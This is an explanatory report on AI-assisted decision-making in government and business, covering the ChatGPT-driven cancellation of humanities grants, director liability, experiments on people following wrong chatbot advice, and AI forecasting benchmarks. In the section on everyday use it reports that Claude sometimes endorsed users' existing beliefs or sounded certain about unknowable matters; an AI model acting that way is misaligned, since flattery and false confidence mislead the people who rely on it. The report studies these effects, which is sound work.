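American officials used ChatGPT for the more routine job of sorting grants. Early in 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to end spending connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff at the National Endowment for the Humanities, which funds work in subjects such as history and philosophy, rated its grants by how closely they related to DEI and similar topics. Two officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then looked for more grants to cancel. Neither had experience managing grants or assessing humanities research.

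Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions of grants that the agency's staff had marked as unrelated. He asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and requested a yes or no with a brief explanation, in fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and later admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

Some of ChatGPT's answers made little sense. McMahon (2026), the judge in the resulting lawsuit, *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, describes one project that was a history of how the plastics industry influenced American building codes. ChatGPT answered yes for that project, giving a reason that mentioned waste management and infrastructure but nothing about diversity, equity or inclusion. It also answered yes for a project to recover damaged ancient writings attributed to Moses, and for a study of China's persecution of the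 Uyghurs.

The errors came partly from how the question was worded. The words "at all" meant that even a remote connection could justify a yes, and the short descriptions gave ChatGPT little other information. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to highlight why a grant might relate to DEI. This gave him reasons to cancel grants, but he had no similar step for finding reasons to keep them.

Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox read the descriptions but none of the applications. The judge also found no evidence that either man had meaningfully reviewed whether ChatGPT's reasons made sense (quoted in thevergetoday.pages.dev, *Doge chatgpt grants canceled*, 2026). Comparing the plastics answer with the project's description would have been enough to raise doubts.

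In April 2025 the government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants worth over $100 million. A senior official who had worked at the agency for about two decades could recall only "a couple" of earlier terminations. Some recipients had taken leave from their jobs, as the grants required. In May 2026 Judge McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. She ordered the government to withdraw the termination letters but did not require it to pay the money immediately, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

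ChatGPT's contribution to the damage is hard to measure. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words such as "gay" and "tribal" and compiled a list he labelled "Craziest Grants". The agency's acting chairman testified that the aim was to start again with "a clean slate". Officials with that aim might have cancelled many of the same grants without AI. As at Krafton, the people asking for advice already favoured a conclusion, and ChatGPT made it easier for them to act on it.

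### A board observer and a prime minister's second opinion

Well-documented cases of delegation that worked are much harder to find. The nearest candidate is Aiden Insight, an AI system at International Holding Company (IHC), an investment group in Abu Dhabi. IHC (2024) announced in February that Aiden would supply its board with data analysis and risk assessments. The Abu Dhabi Media Office describes Aiden as a non-voting observer, so the directors still make the decisions.

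IHC says in an announcement on Zawya that Aiden analysed decades of business data at its first board meeting, in May 2024, and enabled the directors to make well-informed decisions. In another announcement on Zawya, the company claims that working with Aiden has "significantly enhanced" the board's decision-making.

These claims are weak evidence because they come from IHC itself, which promotes Aiden as a pioneering step in corporate governance. To test them, an outsider would need to know what the directors intended before seeing Aiden's advice, what they did afterwards and how the decision turned out. IHC's first announcement named G42 and Microsoft as suppliers of the technology, but a later one named a developer called aleria. If the system changed, its performance in 2024 would be a poor guide to the later version.

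In August 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told a newspaper that he often uses AI tools such as ChatGPT for "a second opinion". *AI in government?* (Danh, 2025) quotes the kinds of question he asks, including what others have done and whether "we think the complete opposite". Asking for the opposite view is sensible because it may bring up objections that his staff have missed.

UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* reports that after Kristersson faced criticism, his spokesperson replied that he does not put sensitive information into the tools. That reply addresses the risk of leaks but not the risk that bad advice will influence policy. Kristersson named no decision that the tools had affected, so the public cannot tell whether they helped him, misled him or made no difference.

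### Why poor judgement stays out of sight

Invented facts are relatively easy to expose. The supposed author of a cited book, for example, can confirm by email whether it exists. No similar check can show whether a province should spend its money on keeping nurses or hiring new ones. If the plan disappoints, its defenders can blame the economy or how officials carried it out, and nobody will see the results of the plan the province rejected.

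In Hill's chain from analyst to executive, poor judgement can enter a decision without anyone making an obvious mistake. Hill calls the cause *qualification attrition*, the loss of important assumptions, doubts and dissent as advice is passed on. Suppose an analyst writes that a new clinic will save money if the region can fill its nursing vacancies. The AI shortens this to "should save money, subject to staffing", and the manager includes only the saving in the executive's briefing. Each version is a reasonable summary of the one before, but the executive approves the clinic without learning that the saving depends on hiring nurses. Hill's argument is theoretical and includes no data on how often this happens.

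A made-up example shows how far these differences could distort the public record. Suppose organisations publish 1,000 reports prepared with AI, 50 with invented sources and another 50 with badly judged recommendations. If outsiders discover 40 per cent of the first group and 2 per cent of the second, the press will report 20 cases of invented sources and one of poor judgement. Readers will conclude that invention is 20 times as common, although the two are equally common. Even if there were 250 badly judged reports, the press would report only five.

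Other records of these errors also depend on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Major N.L. healthcare report contains errors likely generated by A.I* (2025) is a copy of The Independent's article, filed under an entry for the Newfoundland case. Counting entries in such a database mostly measures what journalists have found. It also leaves out the total number of reports, grant reviews and board papers that organisations have prepared with AI, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

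The Krafton and humanities cases are exceptions that help explain the pattern. Both involved poor judgement, and the details became public because people with money at stake sued and obtained internal messages and testimony. Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, so even then the record was incomplete. *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies*, a commentary by the law firm Sidley, warns executives that their conversations with AI tools may not be legally privileged and could become evidence. Executives who heed that warning may keep fewer records, which would make future cases harder to study.

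Good advice also goes unrecorded, because a manager who avoids a bad purchase after an AI system spots a problem has no reason to tell a journalist. The known cases therefore show how delegating to AI can fail, but not whether it fails more often than relying on advice from people.

### Who answers for the advice

Existing law was enough to hold organisations responsible in these cases. Australia's employment department recovered money from Deloitte because the report fell short of professional standards. Krafton lost its case under the terms of its contract, and the American government lost under the constitution and the law governing the agency.

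The humanities ruling comes closest to stating a general principle. According to *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants*, a summary by the law firm Feldesman, the judge called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and held that using it did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. The same reasoning could apply to a company that chooses an AI system and acts on its output, but this is one trial court's ruling on a government's constitutional duties, and other courts are free to treat companies differently.

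Those held responsible did not always bear the full consequences. Deloitte kept more than three-quarters of the value of its Australian contract. The individuals who consulted the AI were also less exposed legally than their organisations. The shareholders sued Krafton rather than Kim, and the plaintiffs in the humanities case sued Fox and Cavanaugh only in their official capacities.

It is unclear how company directors' duties apply to AI advice. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and board committees. It also protects reliance on outside experts if the company selected them with reasonable care and the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the experts' competence. But the statute refers to experts as persons,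 and a chatbot may not qualify.

On that reading, a director who follows a chatbot's advice directly may have no protection, while one who relies on a finance chief's AI-assisted report is probably protected. Directors would then have a reason to get AI advice through an employee, even if the employee checked very little of it.

In Britain, section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement. They can still take advice, so consulting an AI system should be compatible with this duty. Adopting the system's conclusion without weighing the reasons for it is much harder to reconcile with the duty.

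Neither American ruling settles whether a director who defers to an AI system in good faith, and turns out to be wrong, has breached a duty to the company. The Krafton case concerned a contract, and the company is South Korean, so the court did not have to consider whether Delaware's protection covers a director who relies on ChatGPT. The humanities case did not involve company directors.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to override the output and remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Once these rules apply, they will cover uses such as screening job applicants and assessing whether someone can repay a loan. They would not normally cover a board that asks a general-purpose chatbot whether to buy a competitor. Even where the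 rules apply, overseers who know about automation bias may still follow wrong advice.

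## Do people follow AI advice when it is wrong?

In experiments, people often follow AI advice that is wrong. In one set of studies, participants who consulted a chatbot adopted its wrong answers about three-quarters of the time. In an aircraft-spotting test, young adults followed wrong advice in fewer than one trial in five, and army cadets in fewer than one in ten. The rates differ partly because the tasks differed and partly because the researchers counted differently. Very few of the people tested work as executives or intelligence analysts.

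### How researchers test it

In the standard design, which Schemmer and colleagues used, participants give a first answer, receive advice, and then give a final answer. Many researchers also make some of the advice wrong on purpose and choose at random who sees it. An AI's natural mistakes might occur mostly on hard questions, so researchers who relied on them could not tell whether the advice or the difficulty had caused a participant's error.

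When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the *weight on advice*:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a manager forecasts sales of 200 units, an AI forecasts 300 and the manager settles on 240. The manager moved 40 units towards a forecast that was 100 units away, so the weight on advice is 40 ÷ 100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the manager ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. The weight is undefined when the advice matches the manager's first forecast.

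The weight measures how far someone moved toward the advice, not whether they should have. If actual sales are 290, the advice cut the manager's error from 90 units to 50, but if they are 210, it raised the error from 10 to 30. For yes-or-no questions, researchers instead count how often people switch to the adviser's answer.

### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey showed in 2015 that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, which psychologists call *algorithm aversion*. This seems to contradict the *algorithm appreciation* that Logg, Minson and Moore reported in 2019. In their study, people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

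Hill points out that the two findings concern different conditions. Someone can favour an algorithm at first and abandon it after seeing it make a mistake. But this aversion protects people only if they find out that the advice was wrong, and boards often do not.

Logg and her colleagues also tested national security professionals who made forecasts regularly. These professionals relied less on algorithmic advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. Experience may therefore make people less likely to follow advice, whether it is good or bad. Rejecting good advice can be disastrous. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

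The advisers in this older research mostly supplied a number or a category, while a chatbot also gives reasons and answers questions about them.

### The "cognitive surrender" experiments

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) tested 1,372 people on seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

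Participants could consult a chatbot running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, participants with access to the chatbot opened it on just over half of the puzzles. The table shows how often participants in each experiment followed its answer after opening it.

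| Experiment and condition | Followed right answers (per cent) | Followed wrong answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| 1: university laboratory | 92.7 | 79.8 |
| 2: no time limit | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| 2: 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4 | 72.3 |
| 3: no reward or feedback | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| 3: payment for right answers, with immediate feedback | 92.2 | 57.7 |

Payment and feedback helped participants tell the chatbot's right answers from its wrong ones, but they still followed more than half of the wrong ones. Across all three experiments, participants who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong adopted its answer 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and solved the puzzle 19.7 per cent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 per cent of the time.

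These rates overstate how often the chatbot misled people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Shaw and Nave did not ask participants for their own answers before showing them the advice. Instead, they compared participants with people who had no AI, who solved only 45.8 per cent of the puzzles in the first experiment. Many participants who accepted the tempting wrong answer would probably have reached it themselves.

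Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, people with access to it solved 31.5 per cent of the puzzles, 14.3 percentage points less than people without AI. They opened the chat on 52.8 per cent of those puzzles. If an unopened chat did no harm, opening it lowered accuracy by about 27 points.

When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it about 80 times out of 100. In roughly 27 of those 80 cases they would have been right without it, so these are clear cases of over-reliance. If we also count errors that a feasible check would have caught, nearly all 80 are over-reliance, because a little arithmetic is enough to check most puzzles of this kind.

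The high rate of following wrong answers also does not show that participants should have used the chatbot less. Participants' accuracy rose to 71.0 per cent when the chatbot was right, so even a chatbot that was wrong half the time raised their average accuracy to about 51 per cent.

Shaw and Nave use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with *cognitive offloading*, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking about it. However, they classified cases by the participant's final answer and did not observe the thinking behind it. Their count of surrenders therefore includes people who studied the chatbot's explanation carefully and were fooled by it, and leaves out people who accepted a right answer without thinking. The experiments are strong evidence that people adopt wrong answers, but weaker evidence about how little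 they think first.

The chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, average confidence was 77.0 per cent among those with access and 65.3 per cent among those without. Confidence did not fall significantly when the chatbot happened to give participants more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence after every puzzle, confidence did not differ significantly between puzzles where the chatbot was right and those where it was wrong.

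This confidence may matter as much as the errors, because a confident person has less reason to ask for a second opinion. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports a related effect, which persisted even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. That is a problem for intelligence analysts, because "I don't know" is sometimes the most useful answer they can give.

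### Spotting enemy aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Participants learned to look at the wings and tail, practised five times and then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft.

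After most answers, participants saw advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right, whether it came from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and whether the adviser was described as extensively tested or still being tested. Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human. When the adviser was still being tested, they changed them more often for the AI than for the human. This suggests that people's preference for algorithms or humans depends partly on what they are told about the adviser's reliability.

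Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants' background in AI by combining their knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 per cent for people with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent in the middle of the scale and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn see this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. On their account, novices distrust AI, people with some experience rely on it too much, and experienced people come closest to relying on it the right amount.

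A group that switches more often relies on the AI more, but may not over-rely on it, because the switching rates count switches to both right and wrong advice. Only 25 of the 9,000 people correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI, so the group at the top of that scale is small.

Another result supports the theory better. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected a mistake rose from around 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. Guessing and then switching at random would give about 50 per cent, so the group with the least AI background showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad.

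In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier questions, where participants could see enough to check the advice, the cadets followed wrong AI advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the civilians 18.2 per cent. These figures adjust for differences such as age, practice scores and AI background.

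The cadets were also more selective, switching 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was not. The civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases. General trust in AI does not explain this difference, because the two groups had almost the same average trust score.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may have helped the cadets, but acknowledge they cannot prove it. Another possible explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly in the practice questions, compared with 52 per cent for the civilians, who were close to guessing. People who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The statistical adjustment should remove some of the effect of this difference in skill, but five practice questions are a rough measure. The civilians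 also took part three years earlier, before ChatGPT was widely used.

Another of the study's conclusions looks doubtful. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected right advice much more often than they followed wrong advice. Among civilians, the shares were 45.1 and 9.0 per cent of trials. They write that they looked only at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but they seem to have included advice that agreed with it too. They analysed 1,592 trials, whereas with 702 civilians, five easier questions each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect only about 1,560 trials with any AI advice.

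If the analysis did include advice that agreed with the first answer, many of the people counted as rejecting right advice were already right and had nothing to change. The rates for following wrong advice, 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, would also be too low, because they would include people who had already made the AI's mistake and could not switch to it. The rates among people who started with the right answer could be much higher.

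### Who over-relies?

The aircraft studies suggest that experience with the task or with AI may protect people from following wrong advice. A person can have one without the other. A veteran analyst, for example, may know a region well but have little idea when a language model's claims are made up. Neither study tested which kind of experience matters more for difficult judgements.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who did better on a short reasoning test were less likely to follow the chatbot's wrong answers, while people who trusted AI more were much more likely to follow them. The finding about trust seems to conflict with other studies, in which people's trust in AI was a poor predictor of whether they relied on it. But participants rated their trust after solving the puzzles, so the link may exist partly because relying on the chatbot raised their trust in it.

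As the table shows, people with 30 seconds per puzzle did not follow wrong answers more often than people with unlimited time. But when shown a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6.2 per cent of the time, about 12 percentage points less than people with unlimited time. Executives who feel rushed might therefore remain suspicious of AI advice but lack the time to work out what is wrong with it. This inference is tentative, since executives usually have longer than 30 seconds.

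None of these experiments compared senior people with their juniors. Charter's survey did, but it did not test whether either group followed wrong advice. Senior people may have more experience to help them recognise a bad recommendation, but their staff may be reluctant to point out the problem.

### Evidence from everyday use

Researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed people who use generative AI in office and professional work. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), they found that people with more confidence in the AI said they did less critical thinking. Hill notes that the survey does not show that AI caused a decline. People may reasonably think less about easy tasks and also be more confident that AI can do them.

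Such surveys also cannot measure how often people follow wrong advice. People cannot report deferring if they didn't notice it, and they may remember thinking hard about advice but still have accepted a mistake. What executives told Charter about their fact-checking has the same problem.

Records of real conversations do not depend on people's memories. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, from one week in December 2025. Several of the researchers work for Anthropic. They used a Claude model to rate each conversation for its potential to do three things:

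- distort the user's beliefs about reality;
- replace the user's moral judgements with the AI's;
- take over decisions or actions that depend on the user's values.

Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common of these, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found that Claude more often endorsed what users already believed, or sounded certain about things nobody could know, than invented facts. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. In 0.018 per cent, they showed signs of having acted against their own values, such as regret at having sent a message Claude had written.

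These rates are shares of all conversations, whereas Shaw and Nave's 80 per cent is a share of the cases in which the AI was wrong. Suppose the AI gives wrong advice in five of 1,000 conversations, and users follow it in four. An experimenter would report that people followed wrong advice 80 per cent of the time, while someone counting all conversations would report 0.4 per cent. Most of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied gave users little opportunity to hand over an important judgement. About 40 per cent were about software development, for example.

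Moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent of those about health, and less than 1 per cent of those about software. Sharma and colleagues think the risk is greatest where decisions depend on personal values. Business strategy also involves values and other people's motives, so it may resemble the riskier subjects more than software does. But the study covered consumer accounts, so it offers no direct evidence about boardrooms.

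The researchers think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, because a user who regrets following advice may never return to say so. Users' satisfaction can't replace such evidence, because in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a higher share of approving ratings than average.

Sharma and colleagues also distinguish harm from deference, because a person can defer to good advice and end up with accurate beliefs and a decision that suits them. Their study therefore shows how often a conversation looks likely to leave people worse off, not how often they defer to AI.

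### How far the results apply to boardrooms and agencies

Wharton Executive Education (2026), part of the business school where Shaw and Nave did the research, says the experiments have significant implications for managers. However, the participants came from a university laboratory and an online research service, and they were solving puzzles. Executives should be harder to mislead, because they usually know more about their business than the participants knew about the puzzles, and they have colleagues to consult and far more than 20 cents at stake.

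Other differences could make executives easier to mislead. Strategic advice is much harder to check than the answer to a puzzle. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, and AI advisers in real use may be right much more often. According to a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Executives may therefore stop checking an adviser that has usually been right. Some executives will probably accept fluent but wrong advice, but the 80 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often.

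The West Point results are more relevant to agencies, particularly to staff who identify objects in images. But the cadets were students who knew there was a right answer and had a guide to it. An analyst judging whether a government intends to invade has no such guide. The national security professionals in Logg's research were closer to working analysts because they made forecasts for a living, and their main mistake was giving good advice too little weight. That research predates modern chatbots, so it cannot show whether professionals would be as resistant to an adviser that argues its case.

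## Does AI advice improve business decisions, strategy and forecasts?

People usually perform better with an AI's help than without it. But on average, a person working with an AI does worse than the better of the two alone. Few studies compare AI with the colleagues or consultants an executive might ask instead. The best AI forecasting systems now appear to match skilled human forecasters on questions that resolve within months. There is much less evidence about mergers and other strategic decisions, because their results take years to appear.

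The right comparison depends on the choice a company faces. A company considering a chatbot for its staff needs to compare assisted staff with unassisted staff. Before letting an AI decide alone, it needs to know whether a human reviewer would improve the AI's decisions. An executive choosing between asking ChatGPT and calling a meeting needs to compare ChatGPT with human advisers.

### People with AI, people alone and AI alone

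*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual scores are spread). People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 lower than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.07 to 0.39 lower).

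Two experiments with the same design show how both results can be true. The AI was right 73 per cent of the time in each, but people were much better at one task than the other.

| Task | People alone (per cent right) | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81 | 73 | 90 |

The AI raised people's accuracy on the hotel reviews by 14 points, but accepting every answer it gave would have added another 4. On the birds, people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern across their sample. The combination beat people by 0.46 where they were better than the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where it was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

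The kind of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better of the two by 0.27 when people had to choose from a fixed set of options, and better by 0.19 when they had to create something, such as a text or an image, although the true difference for creation tasks could be zero. Approving a loan is a choice between options, while drafting possible strategies is closer to creation. Executives might therefore gain more from asking an AI for options than from asking which one to pick, but the analysis did not test this directly.

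Losing to the better of the two is a less serious failing than it sounds, because experimenters identify the better performer after marking the answers, whereas a company usually has to choose beforehand. Luck also inflates the higher score. If two equally able students sit an exam, the higher mark will usually overstate their ability.

Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, and found nearly the same pattern. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow the second comparison, because most experimenters did not measure how the AI performed alone.

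AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for this update. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some errors probably remain. The results also mix speed, accuracy and creative quality, so they are a poor guide to how much a particular business decision would improve. Managers can make more use of the finding that combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but it suggests an alternative to having a person review every AI recommendation.

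### Small businesses and bank customers

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs for five months. They gave a randomly chosen group of them a GPT-4 assistant that answered business questions over WhatsApp, and found no clear average effect on revenue and profits.

The average combined two opposite effects. Entrepreneurs whose businesses were already doing well improved by just over 15 per cent with the assistant, while those who had been doing badly did about 8 per cent worse. The researchers could not explain this difference by the questions the two groups asked or the advice they received, and attribute it to which advice the entrepreneurs chose and how they carried it out. A company that tested an AI adviser only by grading its answers would not detect such a difference.

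Differences between subgroups in one trial may not appear in later trials, and small firms in Kenya are very different from a multinational. Still, the finding is consistent with Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that people need some skill of their own to benefit fully from AI advice.

Professionals do not always improve on an AI's recommendations either. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, worked with a large German savings bank that was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. They trained a neural network on about 1.06 million past loans to predict which borrowers would default. Then 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and made final recommendations. Their recommendations differed from the AI's in 30 per cent of cases and were about 3 percentage points less accurate on average. Chance could easily explain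 that gap, but with so few bankers, the data are also compatible with a true loss of about 8 points.

Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone, especially for riskier loans. They followed this joint advice about as closely as advice the researchers described simply as a banker's. A further online experiment suggested that a banker's involvement increased emotional trust, and found no evidence that people followed the advice more because they thought it was better.

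The extra reliance made customers better off because seven of the ten recommendations they saw were right, whether they came from the AI or from a banker working with it. If most of the recommendations had been wrong, the extra reliance would have cost them money. Directors might respond similarly when a trusted executive presents an AI's recommendation, but the experiment did not involve boards.

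### Asking ChatGPT or asking colleagues

The best-known experiment on executives compares AI with human advisers. In *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025) asked nearly 300 managers and executives to forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. *AI made executives worse at stock picking* (Çelebi, 2025) describes the procedure. Participants looked at a chart of the recent price and privately predicted the price a month later. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to discuss the forecast in small groups or to consult ChatGPT without talking to anyone. Everyone then made a second forecast.

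Participants who used ChatGPT raised their forecasts by $5.11 on average, while those who talked to colleagues lowered theirs by $2.20. A month later, the ChatGPT group's revised forecasts proved less accurate than their original ones, while the discussion group's proved more accurate.

The researchers also counted forecasts with decimals, which they treated as a sign of overconfidence. These became more common in the ChatGPT group and less common in the discussion group. The measure is weak because someone could copy a precise figure from ChatGPT without feeling sure of it.

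The finding about accuracy depends on how a single price moved. Suppose everyone first predicted $130, then revised by their group's average change, to $135.11 in the ChatGPT group and $127.80 in the discussion group. If the price ended at $125, the ChatGPT group's error would have grown from $5 to $10.11, while the discussion group's would have shrunk to $2.80. If it ended at $140, the same ChatGPT advice would have looked helpful, because that group's error would have shrunk from $10 to $4.89 while the discussion group's grew to $12.20. Recruiting 3,000 executives instead of 300 would not have fixed this, because they would all have been predicting the same price.

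The finding about optimism is stronger because it does not depend on what the price did next. One month of Nvidia's share price could not prove that the executives received flawed advice, but other research suggests that ChatGPT's optimism probably reflected a common flaw. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models expect recent trends in share prices to continue, although the returns on individual stocks tend to reverse. The models were also too optimistic overall. Rewording the prompt reduced the trend-following only modestly, according to Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026).

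Parra-Moyano and colleagues sensibly recommend combining AI with discussion among colleagues, but neither group in their experiment did both, so it does not show that the combination works. The version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, and a system that reads the latest news might give different advice.

### Predicting which ventures will succeed

AI looks better in a comparison that covers 30 outcomes instead of one. In a draft paper, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) selected 30 technology projects that were still raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter in autumn 2025. They asked roughly 20 language models which projects would raise the most. No model could have learned the results in training, because the fundraising hadn't finished.

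The researchers also recruited 346 managers. Each manager compared three pairs of projects, and the researchers combined these choices into one ranking. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects. The table's last column compares the money raised by a forecaster's five favourites with that raised by the five most successful projects.

| Forecaster | Correlation with the actual ranking | Pairs in the right order (per cent) | Share of top-five funds captured (per cent) |
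|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 | 79 | over 83 |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67 | 50 |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56 | 85 |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50 | 19 |

The managers' overall ranking was barely better than chance, but they identified the big successes about as well as the leading models did. A venture fund would care more about this result than about the correlation. One project raised $10 and another almost $482,000, so a forecaster who finds the few large winners can be wrong about many of the others and still do well. The university press release *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures* (Smelser, 2026) does not mention how well the managers identified the big successes.

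Averaging the best investor's ranking with Gemini's reduced the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which adding human judgement to that of a more accurate AI makes the result less accurate than the AI alone. However, they averaged the rankings after the fact. An investor who had seen Gemini's reasoning might have changed only the rankings they had good reason to change.

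Some features of the comparison favor the AI. The researchers could pick out Gemini after seeing all the results, but a firm would have to choose a model in advance. Anthropic's Claude models finished near the bottom despite doing well on common tests of AI ability. The gap between Gemini and the best investor narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.063). The investors and models all worked from 500-word summaries written by GPT-5, without the research an investor would normally do.

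When the researchers repeated the test on 26 new projects with only AI models, the correlations were slightly lower, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and the GPT-5 models again did well. A company that screens hundreds of similar proposals therefore has good reason to try an AI ranking as a first filter.

### AI against skilled forecasters

Forecasting tournaments provide the best evidence for deferring to AI, because they include many questions with clear answers. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events. ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80 per cent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while always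 answering 50 per cent scores 0.25.

AI systems appear to have caught up quickly with superforecasters. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081 (lower is better). A later update, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, put the gap at 0.017 and projected that it would close in November 2026. The gap had probably closed by July 2026, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The accuracy of the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' (p = 0.41).

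That result is consistent with equal accuracy but does not prove it. The superforecasters last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to adjust for difficulty to compare answers to different questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* raised this objection before the July results. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasts, but the institute also acknowledges the weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

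Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price implies a probability. Forecasters see that price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 human and AI forecasters and found none that reliably beat the price, although Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close. Their scores on these questions may be similar partly because both stayed near the market price. An executive who asks an AI about their own company's plans usually has no such price to give it.

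People and AI systems answered the same questions in the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, a forecasting competition with hundreds of entrants. Questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether American states would restrict data centre construction. AI systems finished first, second and fifth on 5 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

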